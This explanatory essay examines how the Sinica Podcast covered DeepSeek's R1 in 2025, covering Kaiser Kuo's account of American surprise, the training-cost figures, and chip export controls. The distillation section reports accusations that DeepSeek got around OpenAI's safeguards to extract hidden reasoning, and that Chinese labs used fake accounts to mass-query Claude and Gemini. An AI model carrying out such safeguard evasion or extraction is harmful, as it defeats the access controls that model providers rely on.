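# The Sinica Podcast on DeepSeek and Chinese frontier AI models in 2025

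## The podcast, the R1 release and the episodes that discussed it

The Sinica Podcast is a weekly English-language programme on Chinese current affairs. Kaiser Kuo, its host, and Jeremy Goldkorn started it in Beijing in April 2010. In 2016 it moved to the United States as part of the media company SupChina, according to the University of Pittsburgh's announcement of a lecture by Kuo, *The "DeepSeek Moment"* (2025). SupChina later became The China Project and then closed, and Sinica stopped for a while. Kuo revived it on 15 February 2024, with Goldkorn as his guest. During 2025, Kuo travelled between Beijing and Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

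Kuo states the show's aim at the start of each episode. In the February 2025 episode *Is the U.S. Experiencing a Narrative Shift on China?*, he promised conversations that "shed more light and bring less heat" to how people think and talk about China. The Center for East Asian Studies at the University of Wisconsin-Madison supports the podcast. Episodes are free, and paying subscribers also get full transcripts, essays by Kuo and columns by other writers on China.

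Kuo seems to expect an informed audience. In *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, Kuo (2025) ran through the Biden administration's chip rules and added that all his listeners doubtless knew about them already. His guests are mostly scholars, journalists, diplomats and analysts. Kuo has some background in the Chinese technology business, and in *The World AI Conference in Shanghai*, Kuo (2025) mentions working at the search company Baidu alongside the AI researcher Andrew Ng. But Sinica is a programme about China that took up AI because it had become part of that subject, which affects what the podcast can contribute on a topic like DeepSeek.

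### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded by Liang Wenfeng, grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which traded using computer models. In a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, published by Sinica as *The DeepSeek Moment* (2025), Kuo said Liang moved from finance to AI because Xi Jinping had cracked down on quantitative funds and wanted clever people doing real science. Kuo offered no dates or evidence for the link, so it is best read as his interpretation.

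DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempted many problems, many of them in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and training reinforced the working that led to correct answers. Over many rounds the working grew longer, and the model began to check itself and start again when an approach failed. OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. R1 was surprising because a little-known Chinese company had come so close to a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and then released its own for free.

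Anyone could download R1's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*, the notes to another podcast, used the common label "open-source" for DeepSeek's models. "Open-weight" is more precise, because a company can publish the weights without releasing the training data and code.

Share prices hardly moved for a week after R1's release, but on 27 January investors sold. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, fell by nearly 18%, and the wider sell-off in technology shares wiped out about $1 trillion, according to the Asia Society's *The DeepSeek Moment* (2025), published two days later. Investors feared that if a good model needed far less computing than expected, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The one-day fall reflected expectations about future demand and is weak evidence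 about how R1 was made, but it turned a technical release into a political event. People in the technology industry called the release AI's "Sputnik moment", as Just Security noted, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American companies.

People immediately began arguing about how DeepSeek had built its models. One argument was over a cost figure of $5.6 million, which covered only the computing time for a model's final training run, not earlier experiments, staff or hardware purchases. Another was over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek openly used R1's answers to train a set of smaller models, but it was accused of also training on ChatGPT's answers without permission.

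US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, were the background to both. Three Nvidia chips come up often in the debate over these controls. Nvidia designed the H800 and later the H20 for China, to comply with the US limits. The H200 is a stronger chip, which Trump said in December 2025 he would approve for vetted Chinese buyers.

### The 2025 episodes

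Sinica was a little late to cover the R1 release and the sell-off. On 30 January, three days after the sell-off, it published a panel recorded the previous November, because Kuo was resting after ten days in the Alps. By then, the Asia Society had announced a three-part webinar series on DeepSeek, with Lizzi Lee, a recent Sinica guest, moderating the first part.

Kuo's own first episode on the subject, with Goldkorn, appeared on 3 February and focused on American opinion. In January large numbers of TikTok users had signed up to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, calling themselves "TikTok refugees", and many had come away thinking that they had been misled about China. Kuo saw R1 as the second shock to American attitudes in a few weeks, and arguably the bigger one. He said that neither man was equipped to discuss the model's finer technical details, and that he would have somebody back on the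 show to deal with the distillation question and the $5.6 million.

The promised guest was probably Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA Albright Stonebridge and a regular on the show. The notes to the same episode, *Is the U.S. Experiencing a Narrative Shift on China?*, list Triolo's newsletter among Kuo's recommendations. The dated episode list in Kuo's *Sinica Podcast* feed has no Triolo episode between January and the end of June, and Kuo's later *Sinica Podcast* listing shows only the economic historian Adam Tooze and a programme about cooking in July. Triolo appeared on 6 August, and the occasion by then was a conference in Shanghai. If he was the promised guest, the follow-up took six months.

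These are the 2025 episodes that bear most directly on DeepSeek and Chinese AI:

| Date on the feed | Guest | Subject | Text free to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February | Jeremy Goldkorn | American attitudes to China after R1 and the "TikTok refugees" | Show notes, opening of transcript |
| 27 March | Jeffrey Ding | How technologies spread through an economy | Show notes, opening of transcript |
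| 14 May | None (Kuo's Carnegie Mellon talk of 17 April) | Why Chinese technology keeps surprising Americans | Full text |
| 4 June | Kendra Schaefer | China's official register of generative AI tools | Show notes |
| 6 August | Paul Triolo and Ryan Cunningham | The World AI Conference in Shanghai | Show notes, opening of transcript |
| 26 December | Paul Triolo | H200 sales and the future of chip controls | Show notes, opening of transcript |

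Of the thirty items on the feed between 9 January and 25 June, four name DeepSeek or AI in the title or the opening lines of the description. None of the six episodes in the table is mainly about R1 or how DeepSeek built it, and no heading in their show notes mentions training cost or distillation. Kuo and his guests may well have touched on both in passing, but nothing in the notes suggests that the technical discussion he had promised in February got its own episode or segment.

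The March episode approaches R1 through diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies the subject, and he summarised his book on it in the opening minutes of *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025). The book compares the first and second industrial revolutions and the contest between the United States and Japan over information technology. In each case, he said, several advanced countries competed over the breakthroughs, and the country that pulled ahead was the one that got the new technology into use across its economy. Ding attributed this largely to education and training, which widen the pool of engineers who can work with the technology. A country needs good channels, as he put it, between its Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities (he grew up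 in Iowa City).

If Ding is right, a single brilliant model doesn't reveal much about national power, and the sell-off was a reaction to the wrong thing. The free release of the weights could matter more than R1's scores, since it lets other firms put the model to use. According to Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Kuo asked whether China's new enthusiasm for open source might close what Ding calls its diffusion deficit. Based on the timestamps, the open-source discussion lasts about five and a half minutes of the 46-minute episode.

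The Carnegie Mellon talk is the fullest statement of Kuo's own position. An earlier date, 20 February, was cancelled, according to a University of Pittsburgh notice titled *The "DeepSeek Moment"*. Kuo gave the talk in April and released the recording in May because another interview had fallen through. Despite the title, the talk is only loosely about DeepSeek. Kuo told the audience he was using the name as shorthand for "a whole cluster of realizations about China's technological capabilities". He again declined to weigh in on distillation. On both occasions in early 2025 for which his words on DeepSeek are free to read, he set the technical dispute aside and talked about the American response.

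Schaefer heads the technology practice at Trivium China, a consultancy. Makers of generative AI tools in China have to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and Schaefer had written a paper analysing the resulting database. Sinica's *Seeking the Next DeepSeek* has headings on state-affiliated and private tools, education and healthcare, regional differences, and blind spots in the data. For anyone trying to judge whether DeepSeek was a one-off, this was probably the most useful approach Kuo aired all year, because it looked beyond one famous company to what the rest of the industry was registering. The number of registrations is weak evidence of how good the tools are, though.

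The August episode was similarly broad. Triolo and Cunningham, a technology investor, had just attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Kuo said exhibitors there showed more than 1,500 Chinese models and signed a supposed $2.3 billion in deals. Sinica's notes, *The World AI Conference in Shanghai*, have headings on AI safety, diffusion and the pressure from domestic alternatives. Kuo also said at the start that he wanted to discuss the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China.

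Triolo returned on 26 December, after Trump's H200 announcement. Kuo introduced him as a good friend and, to his credit, told listeners that both of them had been open about how they felt about American attempts to limit technology exports to China. The show notes list a segment of nearly seven minutes on the good-faith case against the H200 decision, and the episode closes on what would have to happen for critics of the sale to have been right. That is more than many partisans would do. But both speakers were critics of the controls presenting a case they reject, which limits how far the conversation can be relied on.

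Apart from the Carnegie Mellon talk, the free transcripts stop within the first few minutes, often just after the guest answers an opening question. They usually include Kuo's long introductions, so his views are fairly easy to establish, but the guests' are harder. The show notes indicate that a subject came up and roughly how long the speakers spent on it, but not what anyone concluded. A reader cannot tell from them whether Ding thought open source was closing China's diffusion deficit, or how fairly Triolo and Kuo put the argument for controls.

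A few other episodes touched on the same subject. On 21 May Eva Dou of the *Washington Post* discussed Huawei's push into chips under American sanctions. A webinar on 14 August covered AI in public administration and its lessons for Ukraine. On 5 November Lizzi Lee discussed the Chinese economy, and the notes in Kuo's *Sinica Podcast* listing for that winter include a separate heading for China's AI strategy, less than three minutes before the next heading. Goldkorn returned six days later for "We Were Right", in which he and Kuo judged that their February hunch about softening American attitudes had come true. Kuo continued to cover AI in 2026. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), recorded in Beijing, covered the Chinese model Kimi K3 and a reported American push to shut Chinese open-weight models out of the US market.

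### Episodes from the Sinica network

Kuo also distributes podcasts made by other people, whose opinions are easy to mistake for his. Trivium China's podcast joined the Sinica network on 6 March 2025. Its most relevant episode is *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, in which Andrew Polk, the firm's co-founder, interviewed his colleague Schaefer, who also appeared as Kuo's guest. They compared the American and Chinese governments' new AI action plans and discussed the Trump administration's change of course on chip sales.

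*China Talking Points* began on 15 May with an episode about the trade truce and an air battle involving Chinese-built J-10C fighters. Kuo hosts it with Polk and with Eric Olander of the *China-Global South Podcast*, and Lee joins them regularly, so an opinion from the programme is Kuo's only when he is the one speaking. The same applies to his appearances elsewhere. For example, he was the guest on Metacast's *Why the World Keeps Getting Shocked by China's Technological Progress* (2025), a 10 May episode of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* that again started from DeepSeek.

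## Why Americans were shocked: Kuo's explanation and the dispute over cost

Kuo opened his Carnegie Mellon talk by asking how many times Chinese technology would have to shock Americans before they stopped being shocked. In answering, he talked mostly about Americans and left aside DeepSeek's spending and training methods, although both bear on whether the shock was reasonable.

### The argument of the talk

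Kuo attributes the shock partly to overconfidence (Sinica, 2025). He thinks many Americans regard technological innovation as theirs to lead. He said China bothers them more than earlier rivals did because the Soviet Union was only a military peer and Japan only an economic competitor, while China is both.

Kuo then turned to the news. He complained that too few reporters work in China, that most of them trained as political reporters, and that they write up almost everything as a political story, though he doesn't believe that Western media set out to smear China. His example was the pandemic, when reporters used China's authoritarian government to explain why it hid the outbreak, how it contained the virus, why it clung to its zero-COVID policy and why it suddenly dropped the policy. Kuo sees the same habit in coverage of companies such as Tencent, BYD and Huawei, where reporters credit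 state policy and neglect business skill and invention. Someone who knew China only from such stories would have had little reason to expect a company like DeepSeek.

Kuo said Americans also believed that invention depends on political freedom. As vice-president, Joe Biden assured graduating students in 2013 and 2014 that America would always lead in innovation because it was free. This belief implied that an unfree China could copy but never invent, and Kuo thinks an old stereotype of East Asians as skilled imitators reinforced it. China had already undercut other American beliefs, such as the idea that a market economy can succeed only in a democracy. Kuo argued that China's success felt like a threat because these beliefs were part of how Americans saw their own country.

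Many people then explained the success away by saying that DeepSeek was a fluke, that it had stolen intellectual property, or that the Chinese government had unfairly distorted the market. Kuo called these explanations "copium", internet slang (from "cope" and "opium") for stories people tell to soothe themselves after a loss. He didn't name anyone who had offered them.

Kuo also contrasted how the two societies feel about technology. He said Americans are in a "Black Mirror" phase, after the dystopian television series, and worry about surveillance, social media and AI, while China is still in its "Star Trek" phase. For most Chinese people, life improved as their phones and networks got faster, so they associate new technology with rising living standards. Kuo thinks this explains their attitude more than censorship does. He also thinks the attitude helps new tools spread, and he wished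 Ding's book on diffusion had covered it. Americans had a similar respect for technologists in the decades after the Second World War, especially after Sputnik, so he evidently doesn't regard the difference as permanent.

Some of his supporting numbers are less striking than they sound. He said China produces close to 2 million science and engineering graduates a year, compared with 400,000 in the United States. China's population, about four times as large, accounts for most of that gap, and by his own figures a larger share of American graduates take such degrees (20% against 16%).

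Kuo's argument rests on examples, and he offered no evidence that the people who held these beliefs were the ones DeepSeek surprised. He said that R1 had blindsided even Americans who follow AI closely, but that wasn't true of all of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025 that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had taken notice of it a month earlier. DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December, yet investors didn't sell until late January. This fits Kuo's point about poor news coverage fairly well, but it fits less well with a blind spot shared by the whole country, since specialists who read the technical papers saw what was coming. Amodei also suspected that one reason for R1's fame was that it showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer.

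### The "vibe shift"

Kuo and Goldkorn used the phrase "vibe shift" for a change in how Americans talked about China. In their tentative February episode, according to the notes, they discussed whether the change would last, go too far, or be swamped by copium. By September, in *Jasmine Sun on Silicon Valley through a Chinese Mirror*, Kuo (2025) was describing how each side of American politics read the change. Parts of the left looked to China as a country that builds things, while parts of the right misread its success as proof of the virtues of closed borders and ethnic homogeneity. He also disclosed that he consults for Tencent, which develops its own AI models, a connection relevant to weighing his views on Chinese technology.

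In November the two men declared themselves vindicated. The notes to Sinica's *We Were Right* describe a "measurable softening" and cite a poll by the Chicago Council, which surveys Americans about foreign policy, as showing a dramatic move away from containing China. The notes give no figures. In January 2026, Kuo wrote in Sinica's *After the Vibe Shift* that multiple polls had confirmed the change, again without giving numbers.

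Even a large change in such a poll could not show how much DeepSeek contributed. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and the "TikTok refugees" had joined Xiaohongshu only days before. By November, Americans had also lived through a trade war and a truce. The notes for that month's episode list American political disorder as "the biggest factor", along with a softer tone from Chinese diplomats, the decline of the China hawks in Washington and younger people's use of TikTok. The summary and headings in those notes don't mention DeepSeek.

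To isolate R1's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after the sell-off, and even then the Xiaohongshu episode would have made the result hard to interpret. Comparing people who had heard of DeepSeek with people who hadn't would mostly compare those who follow technology news with those who don't. Kuo himself has been inconsistent about the order of events. In February 2025 he correctly put the refugees before R1, but in his January 2026 essay he put them after it. In the same essay, he says the old narrative lost force mainly because of America's declining moral authority. The polls he mentions may well support the claim that attitudes softened, but not that a language model caused the change.

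### What the $5.6 million covered

In February, Kuo promised a discussion of the cost figure and the distillation charge, but the podcast apparently never devoted an episode to them. Much of the evidence is public, and DeepSeek itself published the most useful part.

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is the cost of V3, the general model R1 was built on. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a similar calculation for R1 in a paper in *Nature*, and an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the same details. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a trial version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, and for another 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples took a further 5,000 chip-hours.

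| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
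| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The two totals come to about $5.9 million. The V3 figure leaves out staff and hardware. DeepSeek stated plainly that it also leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours of final tuning can hardly include the cost of training that model.

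The number of hours is plausible. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, so it needs far less computing than its size suggests. DeepSeek also used low-precision arithmetic and had its chips exchange data while they calculated. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model with V3's design and training data, close to the reported 2.8 million. This is only a partial check, because it relies on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the amount of text.

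The R1 figure caused fresh confusion. Reuters' headline, *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), treated $294,000 as a correction of the earlier figure, but it was an additional cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave $300,000 under the headline and mentioned the further $6 million or so only in the body of the article.

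Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are much higher but less certain. Amodei cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, which he said cost about $1 billion, though he cautioned that the report might be wrong. At about $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would alone have cost some $41 million to buy. Bank of America called the $5.6 million claim "misleading" because it left out research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism seems fair to people who repeated the number, but less fair to DeepSeek, which had published the omission next to the figure. A June 2026 headline, The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos Forced a $7.4B DeepSeek Fundraise* (2026), suggests that DeepSeek needed a great deal of capital by then, but it doesn't show what the company spent in 2024.

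### Amodei's cost-trend argument

In January, many people compared the $6 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei objected that this compared the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

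Amodei then argued that even this saving was normal. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so by January 2025 an equally good model should have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, which accounted for another factor of two. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper than Sonnet. Assuming Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost a little under $4 million, so at $5.6 million it was slightly more expensive than the trend would predict.

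The result depends heavily on his guesses. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. If that rate replaces fourfold, the expected cost of V3 is about $9 million, and DeepSeek beat the trend comfortably. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since 2020, and the older figure leaves out better hardware, so fourfold is reasonable. But he runs a competitor of DeepSeek, he didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, and he wrote the essay mainly to defend chip export controls. His claim that V3 was "on-trend at best" is an informed opinion, though his comparison of one run with another is sound whatever the trend.

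He still praised DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations", particularly in how V3 stores its working memory and uses mixture of experts. He also thought it geopolitically significant that, for the first time, the company demonstrating the expected fall in cost was Chinese.

### The distillation dispute

According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary from February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its safeguards to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, which goes further than copying some chatbot answers. If this is true, DeepSeek avoided some of the work of teaching R1 to reason, and the cost of producing that reasoning would appear in OpenAI's accounts.

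DeepSeek answered in September 2025 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It wrote that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly, but it denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of that training. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

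DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm the denial, but there is some indirect evidence for it. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to imitate, scored 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and that the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's data. He added that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used any. Copying was probably unnecessary for R1's reasoning, but this evidence doesn't rule it out.

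American companies made broader accusations in February 2026, which Bouchard (2026) summarised in *AI Distillation Explained*. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was "free-riding" on American models, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. If the figures are right, the scale is considerable, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples. Around the same time, a senior American official claimed that DeepSeek had used distillation for its next model, according to the notes to *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*, a podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

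The accusers are DeepSeek's competitors, though they also hold the account records that would show such activity. Chinese academics have objected to the framing. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) treats distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies and officials have recast as theft. There is a real dispute over what counts as permissible use, but fake accounts are harder to defend as normal practice. Anthropic's and Google's figures concern later campaigns against their own models, so they can't settle how DeepSeek trained R1 in 2024.

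### Testing the diagnosis

Kuo was right about one kind of denial, since later events have counted against dismissing DeepSeek as a fluke. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, prompted talk of a second "DeepSeek moment" with its model Kimi K3, according to CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, though questions about distillation came up again.

But Kuo's idea of copium is too broad. Doubts about the headline cost were correct, and DeepSeek's own report supports them. Amodei raised those doubts and still praised the engineering. Kuo declined to say whether the charge of theft was true, so he could fairly say that some people found it comforting, but not that they were wrong to believe it.

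Kuo's theory also doesn't predict that many Americans would overrate DeepSeek on cost. They believed it had done for $6 million what took American companies billions. If they were unable to take Chinese technology seriously, they should have underrated it. Some of the shock therefore came from bad accounting, and better reporting on the technology would have reduced it. Kuo makes a similar complaint about the news, but this mistake has little to do with American exceptionalism.

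Kuo's claim that Xi Jinping's crackdown on quantitative funds led Liang Wenfeng to AI doesn't fit the dates. Liang's fund, High-Flyer, was already deep in AI by 2020. Its chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, described an investment model that relied entirely on AI in a talk that year, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2025) lists as background to DeepSeek. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023. Regulators had put some pressure on quantitative funds by then, but their best-known intervention came in February 2024, when the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges suspended a large fund, Lingjun, from trading for three days. The crackdown may have encouraged Liang to put more of his effort into DeepSeek before V3 and R1, but it doesn't explain why he took up AI. The claim also conflicts with Kuo's earlier complaint that reporters credit Chinese technology to state policy and overlook the people who run the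 companies, because it credits Xi with a move that Liang's firm had been working towards for years.

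## Whether R1 showed that chip export controls had failed

High-Flyer's early move into AI also matters for the argument over export controls, because it meant Liang was buying chips before the United States restricted their sale. In January 2025 many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the frontier despite them. Kuo was more careful. He had opposed the controls before R1 existed, and he objects mainly to what they will do over a decade or so.

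### What the controls restrict

Kuo traces the policy to 2018, when the first Trump administration restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. The Biden administration went much further on 7 October 2022, with rules that restricted sales and also barred Americans from working on advanced chips in China. *China's Response to U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls* (Kuo, 2024) points out that the restrictions also reach suppliers in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

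Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips, but Sullivan said it should now keep as large a lead as possible. Sinica's December 2025 episode calls this policy the "Sullivan Doctrine" and refers to its collapse in the title.

The 2022 rules had a large gap because they restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. So Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3 and R1. In October 2023 the United States stopped considering connection speed, which barred sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which is much weaker for training but good at inference, or running finished models.

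### Kuo's bet

In his Carnegie Mellon talk, published by Sinica, Kuo said "the jury is out" on how far the controls had slowed China. He was surer that they had "lit a fire" under Chinese engineers and, perhaps just as importantly, the people who finance them. He bet that within ten years China would leapfrog the United States, as it had in mobile payments, 5G networks and high-speed rail, and that Americans would look back on the controls as "a feckless policy that forced the frog to leap".

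Kuo thinks Americans don't fully understand how the controls look from Beijing. China's leaders learned from China's defeat in the First Opium War in 1842 that stronger countries prey on technologically backward ones, so they see an attempt to hold back Chinese technology as a threat to the nation. He also worries that Washington used its leverage too early, while the danger from China was still hypothetical, and so provoked the investment it feared.

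Two days after the sell-off, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) also argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by pushing engineers to do more with limited computing power.

Kuo's three precedents support his forecast better than his explanation for it. China built its high-speed railways with technology bought from Japanese and European manufacturers, and its mobile payment companies faced no American embargo. Huawei was already a leader in 5G when the United States began to cut off its supplies. If China leapfrogged in those industries without export controls to spur it, it may well do so in AI, but then the controls wouldn't be the reason. The forecast also runs to 2035, so neither R1 nor anything since could have settled it.

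### Why R1 was a poor test

Matt Sheehan and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made the opposing case in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), the day after the sell-off. They pointed out that DeepSeek had bought most of the chips it used for training while China could still buy them legally. They thought the controls had only begun to have a real effect in October 2023. American companies were just starting to install Nvidia's next generation of chips, which China had never been allowed to buy, so the gap might widen again.

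DeepSeek was also unusually well supplied with chips. Kevin Xu, a technology investor who had been Kuo's guest in 2024, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* that the company had run its own data centre since about 2019. According to Amodei, the 50,000 Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek were a mix of H800s that had probably arrived before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and H100s that must have been smuggled in, if DeepSeek had any. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the controls. Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips of that generation. If those numbers are right, R1 shows what a talented team could do with a lot of good hardware.

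Amodei and the Carnegie analysts also argued that efficient training doesn't make chips less important. In Amodei's account, a company that learns to train the same model for half the money still spends its full budget, but on a better model, because better models are worth so much. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could adopt them, and whoever had more chips would gain more from them. Winter-Levy added that chips also limit how many experiments a company can run and how many people can use its models. Liang seems to have agreed that chips matter, since he had named access to computing power as DeepSeek's main obstacle.

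This is a strong reply to anyone who thought R1 had made the controls pointless. It is a weaker defense of the 2022 rules, for which R1 was a fairly good test. Those rules let DeepSeek buy chips good enough to train a near-frontier model, so by that measure they failed. Amodei counted the later ban on the H800 as proof that the controls were "working and adapting", but it's hard to see what would count as failure if every Chinese success is treated only as evidence of another loophole to close.

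Opinions on what made DeepSeek efficient did not divide along the same lines as opinions on the controls. Sheehan thought its efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls, which is close to Kuo's view, while Amodei denied that they were the main cause. Xu credited the hedge fund, where engineers had learned to get the most speed out of their own machines. All three may be partly right. DeepSeek had its chips exchange data while they calculated, which helped make up for the H800's slow connections, so the controls probably shaped at least that part of the design.

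Winter-Levy distinguished between two theories of what export controls could achieve. On the most optimistic theory, they could stop China from training any highly capable model, and R1 cast doubt on that. On a more modest theory, they slow China's effort to build a broad AI industry and to spread powerful systems through its economy and armed forces. One good model is weak evidence about the modest theory. Amodei argued for a version of it. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but hardly $100 billion worth, so well-enforced controls could keep China from reaching that scale.

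### The H200 sales

Winter-Levy doubted that Trump would respond to R1 by letting China buy better American chips. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, with 25% of the proceeds to go to the US Treasury.

On Sinica, Triolo called some of the reaction "hyperbole". He said that in the short term the sales would help some Chinese developers keep training and running models on American technology, at some scale. The H200 was better than what most Chinese companies had, but it was a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so he didn't think it would give China a strategic advantage in AI. The episode's notes also describe a "strategic contradiction", because the United States would now sell China more advanced chips than it would let China get the machines to make. The policy may still be coherent, since a country that buys finished chips stays more dependent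 on the seller than one with its own factories.

Triolo's prediction has barely been tested, because few of the chips arrived. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were held up in Hong Kong in November 2026, twelve times as many chips as SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had in early 2025.

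Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether shipments would resume.

In his introduction to the December episode, Kuo asked whether Beijing would let Chinese companies import the H200 in large numbers, given its wish for self-sufficiency. Beijing's decision turned out to matter more than anything Washington decided. Kuo also said he hadn't seen anyone change their mind after Trump's announcement. He suspected that people's opinions of it depended on how far they believed China had already closed the gap.

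### Whether China would have built its own chips anyway

Beijing refused chips that its own companies wanted, which fits Kuo's claim that the controls hardened China's resolve. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

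But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. If the lesson of the Opium War runs as deep as Kuo says, China's leaders already had enough reason to want independence, regardless of what Sullivan did.

The controls probably made the biggest difference to Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia. Xu said in early 2025 that if Washington loosened the controls, DeepSeek would try to buy Nvidia's chips at once. Since DeepSeek can't get enough of them, it has put its engineers to work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade. Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove them on, and DeepSeek has the models but "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly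 on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027, partly because of pressure inside China to use domestic technology. This is good evidence for Kuo's "lit a fire" claim, at least for one important company.

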